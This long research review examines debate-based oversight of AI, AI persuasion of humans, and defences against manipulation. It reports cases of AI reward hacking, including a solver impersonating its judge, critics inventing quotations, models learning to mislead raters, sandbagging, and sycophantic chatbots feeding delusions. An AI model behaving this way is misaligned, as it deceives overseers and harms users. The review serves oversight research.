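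*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with AI debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports the opposite trend with a single consultant. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. Julian Michael pointed out in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in the earlier work believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, so consultancy was bound to look bad in this comparison.

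*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) therefore used a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. On the harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after reading one consultant, 62.0% after reading two who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 65.7% after reading a debate. So more than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from seeing both cases, which the council could get by asking the AI for the best argument on each side. On easy questions, two consultants did as well as a debate.

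The judge of a philosophical debate can usually see any text the debaters can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random, but the gains were smaller when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes from the history of these experiments that some of debate's earlier success came from finding the right quotation rather than from better checking of arguments.

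### Judges who already have an opinion

Most councillors will have some view of digital minds before they read anything. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions but scientists had answers. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims, such as that homemade masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, now an old model, argued from scientific sources over three rounds, and the judges could ask it questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

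Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 60.0% after a consultancy (p < 0.01). The benefit was clear only among judges with mainstream views, for whom the gap was 15.2 percentage points. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

In the consultancies, a convincing argument from one adviser was weak evidence for its conclusion. Judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in about 84% of sessions where it argued for the truth and about 63% where it argued for a falsehood. Half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when the adviser argued against it. Accepting a single argument justified 90% confidence in its conclusion in the council's example, but would justify only about 57% at the rates in this experiment.

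Consultancy looks this bad partly because the adviser is wrong half the time. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time, they would do about as well as after a debate, and with a more reliable adviser they would do better. For this reason some researchers prefer open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would give anyway. Researchers can measure how often that answer is right for claims about COVID-19 but not for claims about digital minds, so the council can't tell whether its adviser is right more than 70% of the time.

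Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated. The five experiments had 507 human participants in total, and each person judged one debate.

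| Experiment and help given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate in the newer experiment is larger and statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final score of 57.6% is less impressive. The judges began below chance, so tossing a coin after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of about 90 people, which gives the final score a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Carro and colleagues also asked other judges about a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be chance.

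Combining the votes of several judges after a debate, and giving confident judges more weight, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A council might therefore do better to vote before its members discuss the debate.

### When the wrong side is more convincing

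Debate is supposed to protect judges from rhetoric, because an opponent can expose it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and 369 people who hadn't read the stories each judged one debate. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common cognitive biases, without changing the facts of the story. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the right person.

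Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that rhetoric can still work in a debate, but two features of the design probably made it look stronger than it would usually be. They kept only rewritten speeches that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the new rhetoric. A live opponent might have helped, since the 88 people who correctly noticed which side was using biased arguments chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

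Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the study used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each one. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Alice and Bob's debate ended on a question that physical evidence would not help the council answer.

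AI judges have had more trouble with confident falsehoods. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had each of five small open models play a truthful speaker, a defender of a falsehood, and the judge. The debates used questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The falsehood could win even with small models, and the judge was often highly confident in it. Each speaker had only one turn, so the truthful one couldn't rebut the other's argument.

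Stronger judges did better in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but not consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be chance (p = 0.068), and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they had more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false view of the topic, it chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards.

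They also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed: minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The result for identical copies counts against HCH, whose members are all copies of one person.

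### Judges who see everything but reason less well

The council can read all forty pages, but it reasons less well than the AI. The most relevant experiments are therefore those where the judge has the whole question and is worse than the debaters at answering it.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a debater stronger than the judge. The debater wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle. A second copy of the debater, acting as critic, said whether it agreed with the answer, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, without a critic. The critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer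 of the wrong answers. Removing later rounds of argument made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections instead of just repeating them. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this. A commenter in the online discussion *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't a real opponent, and that the method is closer to a grader with extra help. The authors accepted that their format was not adversarial.

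A council can't test whether its critic meets the first condition, because the test requires an answer key. The second condition is harder to meet in philosophy than in programming. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can check by tracing through the program. The nearest equivalent in philosophy is a counterexample, such as Alice's person who has lost all feeling. The judge can check it only against their own intuition, which the debate was supposed to improve on.

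The size of the gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated AI systems on an Elo scale, as used in chess, and estimated how often weaker systems could oversee stronger ones in four games. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess would mean that the stronger player wins about ten times as often as the weaker, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. All four rates fell further as the overseen systems became stronger.

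### Debate as a source of training rewards

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AIs. In the most important test of that proposal, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged its solutions, and the judge's approval was the reward. In one version, the model only submitted a solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong and received whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

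Without a critic, the judge increasingly approved of the solver's answers even as they got worse. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, doing so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

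The improvement at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near the peak instead of declining. That stability would be valuable in philosophy, where developers would have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, training by debate will produce tricks of this kind unless someone restricts the players. Telling the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions didn't help, because it was rewarded for defeating them and learned to attack them anyway. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply repaired most of the damage.

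Wells and colleagues also trained models on mathematics through debate, in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This matters for the council because it means an AI can recognize that an answer is wrong and still struggle to persuade a weaker judge, even in mathematics. Irving conceded to Wei Dai that the same could happen in philosophy.

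In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitate debate training with less compute by drafting many arguments and keeping the ones that do best, much like the AI with its 30 drafts. They begin with checkable tasks because they think that if debate can't help there, it almost certainly won't help where success is harder to define. This is a sensible place to start, but success on checkable tasks would be much weaker evidence about philosophy than failure would be. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether their own results will carry over to subjects without verifiable answers. They expect that an AI judge may find it substantially harder there to distinguish sound arguments from flattering or plausible ones.

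### Moral and philosophical questions

None of these experiments measured accuracy on a moral or philosophical question with a credible answer key, though some researchers have run debates on such questions without one. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) adapts Khan and colleagues' debates to tasks on which people disagree. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates on subjective questions, including moral ones. These studies can measure who wins a debate, but not whether the winner's answer is right.

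The second of these studies also found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe, which makes the factual experiments harder to interpret. A capable model's beliefs about factual questions are usually true, so a judge who sides with the more persuasive debater will often be right. Debate will then seem to favour the truth when it actually favours what the model believes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that truth gives AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gives human ones, and raises the similar possibility that AI systems simply argue better for positions they are biased towards.

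On factual questions, researchers could separate the two effects by choosing cases where the model is confidently mistaken, but they can't do this for the rights of digital minds. If both debaters learned from writers who assumed that only living things can suffer, the one arguing against rights for digital minds would have an advantage before the council. If that debater won, researchers couldn't tell whether it won because of this advantage or because it was right.

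## Experiments on AI persuasion and false beliefs

In a debate, a second AI raises objections, but most people who talk to an AI hear from only one. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change people's opinions, usually by asking for an opinion just before and just after. Some studies contact people again later to find out whether the new belief has lasted. Very few test whether people changed their minds for a bad reason, meaning one that would have persuaded them equally well of a false conclusion. The council most needs to know about the reasons, because a changed answer may be harmless if the person heard a good argument and should have changed their mind.

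### AI systems against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

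| Who did the persuading | Preparation | Average shift beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 hours more | 9.7 points |
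| AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Instructions to argue from information | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies that everyone argued about, and the most persuasive of them won £1,000. In coaching sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by about a point after coaching, which could be chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments matched the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

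Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for this charity.

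These experiments all took place in writing, between strangers, with paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a trusted friend, or someone speaking face to face, might do better against an AI.

These results measure changes in people's answers. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore leaves only a small lasting change, but a council that votes the same afternoon would vote before the effect had faded.

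### More claims, and more false ones

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes an AI persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with a baseline of 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Approaches based on moral values or sympathetic listening did worse than the baseline. Across the experiments, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

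Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes other work in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

The models were also less accurate in the conditions where they persuaded best. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of their claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when it was instructed to concentrate on information and 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

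One method closely resembles the selection among 30 drafts in the council's example. The model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When the researchers instead trained these models to imitate earlier successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points but persuasion hardly changed.

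The false claims may be a by-product of saying more rather than the reason people are persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards this view, partly because telling one model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2026 experiments also support this view, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. These experiments also come close to measuring whether people changed their beliefs for bad reasons. The share of false claims that participants heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

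This means a forty-page argument may convince the council partly because of its length. The councillors could check its factual claims one by one. But these experiments can't show whether people ended up with better opinions, because policy questions have no agreed answers to check those opinions against.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect persisted at a follow-up two months later. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since applied the method to theories about events still in progress. The 2024 result was encouraging because it suggested that patiently explaining the evidence can change minds that many people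 had thought closed.

The same method can also promote belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. A fact-checking program classified about 91% of the theories as false.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
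|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In most rows, the changes in the right-hand column are not much larger than those in the middle one, as they would be if truth had a strong natural advantage. With the first version of GPT-4o, people even rated the arguments for the theory as slightly stronger than the arguments against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and said they had learned more from the arguments for it.

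Truth did help in some ways. Very large changes of mind were more common in the right direction. With the first model, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Participants were also more careful about what they would say in public. Arguments against a theory greatly changed what they said they would post on social media, while arguments for it had little effect.

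The instruction to use only accurate claims made the largest difference. It cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. This was partly because the model did not argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore train an AI to give true claims an advantage that listeners don't give them.

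This safeguard would probably be weaker in philosophy. Even when limited to accurate claims, GPT-4o raised belief by 4.6 points by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A false conspiracy theory usually needs some false facts, so banning them makes it harder to argue for. But a bad argument about digital minds could describe the programs' behaviour accurately, quote philosophers correctly, and still depend on an unnoticed change in the meaning of "suffer".

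Costello and colleagues also found that people could be persuaded to give up their new beliefs. After a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level, by 5.8 points with the first model. This is encouraging for questions where someone knows the facts. But no participant heard the accurate case before the misleading one, so part of the drop may have occurred because the correction came last. Scott Alexander was similarly persuaded by whichever book for or against Velikovsky he had read last. Because the correction immediately followed the first conversation, the experiments could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

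### Training on approval

The models in these experiments misled people because researchers told them to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human ratings can also make a model misleading. In this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second "reward" model usually gives the ratings in place of people.

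Researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results under time limits of three and ten minutes. In three set-ups, training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. In one set-up, people accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 65% afterwards. The trained model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to defend them with consistent arguments.

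*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the claim that feedback training teaches models to deceive, but its evidence is weaker than it looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories. Because a model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, it can improve its score only by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They still consider the underlying risk plausible, and say that commercial systems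 trained on users' reactions have shown it in practice.

In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said they had hidden the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long sources either. This is a poor defence of the claim that the set-up was standard, since the original paper never mentioned the choice. But it makes the experiment more relevant to philosophy. Developers can fix the problem for reading questions by giving the reward model the story, but there is no such source for a question about the rights of digital minds, so raters will have only the argument to go on. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, in which a model learned to impersonate its judge, is now better evidence that training on a weak judge's approval can go wrong, though that judge was an AI.

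Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to please users by endorsing whatever they say. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) traces this tendency to feedback training, because users often give good ratings to answers they agree with and spend more time with agreeable chatbots. In the conspiracy experiments, each participant named a theory they found partly believable, and participants rated the AI that supported their theory as more collaborative than the AI that questioned it. Training a model on those ratings would teach it to support such theories.

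### Advice on moral questions

Experiments on moral advice are the closest to the council's situation, and the earliest can be interpreted without knowing the correct moral answer. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for and sometimes against, depending on the wording. The researchers then showed people one of these answers before asking for their own view. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that people's judgements moved with the advice. ChatGPT pushed some people towards each answer, so its advice could not have been a reliable guide to the truth for both groups. The experiment therefore measured belief changed for a bad reason, although it recorded only the answers people gave at the time.

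A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that a recommendation influenced people even without an argument. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had a language model give advice on everyday dilemmas with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have reduced the effect. Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly defer when the advice seems good enough. If the councillors behave like this, they will notice a ridiculous argument, but a subtly flawed one will persuade them as much as a sound one.

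*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that explanations play a larger role in persuasion. In that study, 165 people answered moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted accepted norms. These answers came from a group of people, an AI that answered briefly, or an AI that explained its answers. The AI that gave explanations swayed participants about as much as the human majority did. But even if explanations make an AI more persuasive, the ones in this study supported answers that most people would call wrong.

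People don't need to trust an AI for it to affect them. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study rated human advisers as more trustworthy than the AI but followed the AI's advice just as much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) tested 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced them much as an expert's did, but had less influence on some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions.

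Only one of these experiments tested whether the change lasts. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people use a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms stayed about the same.

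These numbers are hard to interpret because the design leaves open that the shift may reflect regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one the next time, and people who give an unusually low one tend to go up. The chatbot always argued in the direction that this effect would push the ratings anyway. The comparison ratings averaged about 5.5, near the middle of the scale, where the effect would be small. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. But the shift grew over two weeks, as one would expect if people gradually forgot their first rating, whereas the much larger political studies found that such effects shrink. It is still unclear whether a short conversation can durably change someone's moral beliefs.

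### False discoveries in long conversations

Some people have come to believe, after weeks of talking with a chatbot, that they had discovered something very important. In a widely reported case from 2025, Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Another man, Torres, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by "unplugging his mind from this reality". On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Philosophers have long discussed whether the world we experience could be an illusion, but Torres reached his answer while a chatbot kept encouraging him.

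*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* attributes such cases to flattery and argues that they could happen even to an ideal Bayesian, someone who adjusts their beliefs to new evidence exactly as probability theory requires. If so, careful reasoning is not enough protection.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the most detailed record so far, analyses about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots went wrong. Nine of them developed new pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed AI sentience. Two felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities such as scientific institutions or the media.

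These records show lasting beliefs that people held for bad reasons, which the short experiments rarely capture. But they can't show how often this happens or how much of it the chatbots caused, because the researchers studied only people who had come to harm, without a comparison group. Some of these people might have developed similar beliefs without a chatbot.

A mathematician could check Brooks's claim. But someone who becomes convinced, after months of conversation, that their chatbot is conscious may be deluded or may have reached a conclusion that some philosophers take seriously. Often an outsider can judge only how the person came to believe it, for instance whether the chatbot ever disagreed with them.

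The 19 people exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages each, while the persuasion experiments typically lasted six turns. Nobody has run a controlled experiment with anywhere near that many messages per person. A council that consulted one AI about digital minds every week for a year would fall somewhere between the two, and there is hardly any evidence about how that would affect its beliefs.

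## Davidson's proposal to study AI persuaders and protect their listeners

When researchers have an AI argue for false claims, they usually count how many people it persuades. The transcripts could also show how it persuades them. Tom Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes having AIs study how AIs persuade people, on a large scale, so that people can use the results to protect themselves. He compares this to searching software for vulnerabilities to patch them.

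### How the proposal works

1. Researchers collect claims that they know to be true or false, but that most listeners would be unsure about.
2. They train a "persuader" AI to convince people of claims from both groups, using manipulation if it helps. They keep this AI in a secure environment.
3. An "analyser" AI looks through the transcripts for features that are more common in arguments for false claims. It has to describe each feature clearly enough for a person to check whether a text has it.
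4. Researchers train smaller "detector" AIs to spot these features, and teach people to spot them too.
5. The persuader tries again, this time on people with a detector to help them. The cycle repeats until the persuader stops finding new techniques.

Developers then release the detectors but not the persuader. A detector could warn the judge of a debate, monitor a chatbot, or help train other AIs not to manipulate. Some of the features detected would be simple, such as an emotional appeal. Others would be subtler, such as Davidson's example of an argument that uses the word "important" with slightly different meanings in two places. A detector could help with the council's argument about digital minds, which may use "suffer" in the same way.

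The method needs claims already known to be true or false, because a feature is a warning sign only if it is more common in arguments for false claims. Davidson imagines a detector reporting that an argument's features are three times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. A council that started at even odds should then lower its confidence in the claim to 25%. Someone has to count how often the features appear in arguments for true claims and for false ones to get that ratio. Without knowing which claims are true, the analyser could still learn what makes arguments persuasive, but good evidence also makes them persuasive.

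Davidson doubts that his method would work on superintelligent AI, though he thinks it might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times as much effective computing power as those they could otherwise supervise. An AI might hide its best techniques by persuading badly on purpose during the research. A detector that checks one conversation at a time would also miss an AI that undermines a group just by never saying anything good about it. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter, adds that criminals and politicians could use whatever the research discovers. He compares the research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

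### Defences that favour the truth

Davidson calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. A confident tone is symmetric, while a calculation the listener can check is asymmetric, because a false conclusion will usually fail the check. He expects persuaders with true claims to learn asymmetric techniques, since detectors will recognise them as a good sign, and persuaders with false claims to learn to imitate them. The detectors then have to distinguish the imitations from genuine uses. This would be hard in philosophy, where a valid deduction from a false premise looks just like a sound argument.

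Defences can be symmetric too. Suppose again that the council accepts 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 10% of those for false ones, and treats a conclusion as false if it rejects the argument for it. The table shows what two defences would do over 100 arguments of each kind.

| Defence | True conclusions accepted | False conclusions accepted | Belief that acceptance justifies | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
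|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% | 180 |
| Halves all persuasion | 45 | 5 | 90% | 140 |
| Halves persuasion by false arguments only | 90 | 5 | 95% | 185 |

The symmetric defence makes the council harder to fool, but it also makes the council miss half of the truths it would otherwise have learned. It doesn't help against an AI that shows the best of 30 drafts. The council would accept 50 true conclusions and 48 false ones, so acceptance would still justify only about 51% confidence. The asymmetric defence would raise that to 68%.

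### Wei Dai's objection and Finnveden's reply

Wei Dai asked in the comments whether the method would work on philosophical topics. Philosophy has no list of claims whose truth or falsity everyone can be very sure of, and no clear account of which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Some deceptions may work only in philosophy. A persuader that practised on science and history would never use them, so no detector would learn to spot them.

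For example, an AI might describe a long row of minds, each slightly simpler than the last, with a human at one end and one of the company's programs at the other. It asks the councillors where suffering stops. When they can't say, it concludes that the program suffers. Philosophers disagree about when this kind of argument is fair, so researchers could not label it as either manipulation or good reasoning.

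Lukas Finnveden, who had commented on a draft of the proposal, replied that it should be compared with what people would do otherwise. On questions where experience gives no feedback, he expects people to fall back on teaching AIs to imitate human reasoning. The AIs might write what people would write, only faster, or produce arguments that would look good to people, perhaps with the help of amplification or debate. They could also predict what people would conclude after more thought, but he says this would at best speed people up. He thinks one of the few plausible ways to do better is to find habits of reasoning that work on checkable questions and use them on questions that can't be checked. Davidson's proposal does this for the habit of noticing when an argument misleads.

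Imitation keeps human standards, so the councillors could follow the AI's reasoning and object in familiar terms, but it also preserves human errors. Some seventeenth-century followers of Descartes believed that animals feel nothing. An AI that imitated them would have defended that belief faster and at greater length. Asking it to predict their views after more thought would have helped only if more thought would have led them to correct themselves. Teaching an AI to write arguments that look good to people is even riskier, because it selects for persuasiveness.

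Habits learned on checkable questions would help with some errors in philosophy. A change in the meaning of "suffer" is the same fault as a change in the meaning of "important", so a detector trained on scientific arguments might catch it. That training would not particularly prepare it to flag the row of minds. Finnveden points out that selection for practical success made humans much better at philosophy than their chimp-like ancestors. Some ability therefore carries over, but people still disagree about most of philosophy. Wei Dai thinks the approach could help, but that philosophy may partly use a different kind of thinking, which practice on empirical questions would not teach.

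### Warnings and feedback

Experimenters have tested several simpler defences. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that AI systems can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference. Participants gave their opinions right after the conversation, so the study did not measure how long the protection lasts. The issues also had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the warning may have reduced the influence of good arguments as much as bad ones.

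*Just the Facts* (2026) gives some reason to hope that warnings do less harm to good arguments. In that study, an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Telling people that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief in the theories still fell by 9.1 points. The AI lost most of its effect only when it had to argue without facts or reasoned counterarguments. But the two studies differed in topic and wording, and neither compared true and false claims under the same warning.

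In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. The instructions said that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. On the last question, which the researchers chose because the student was unsure of it, the AI still won 79% of them over to its answer. It succeeded slightly more often with false answers (82%) than with true ones (76%), though the difference could be chance. Everyone read the same instructions, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

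Showing people the correct answer after each conversation helped them judge which AI to trust. With this feedback, they followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. The council never learns the correct answer about digital minds, so long experience with its AI might not teach it how far to trust the AI on philosophy.

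### Practice on weakened arguments

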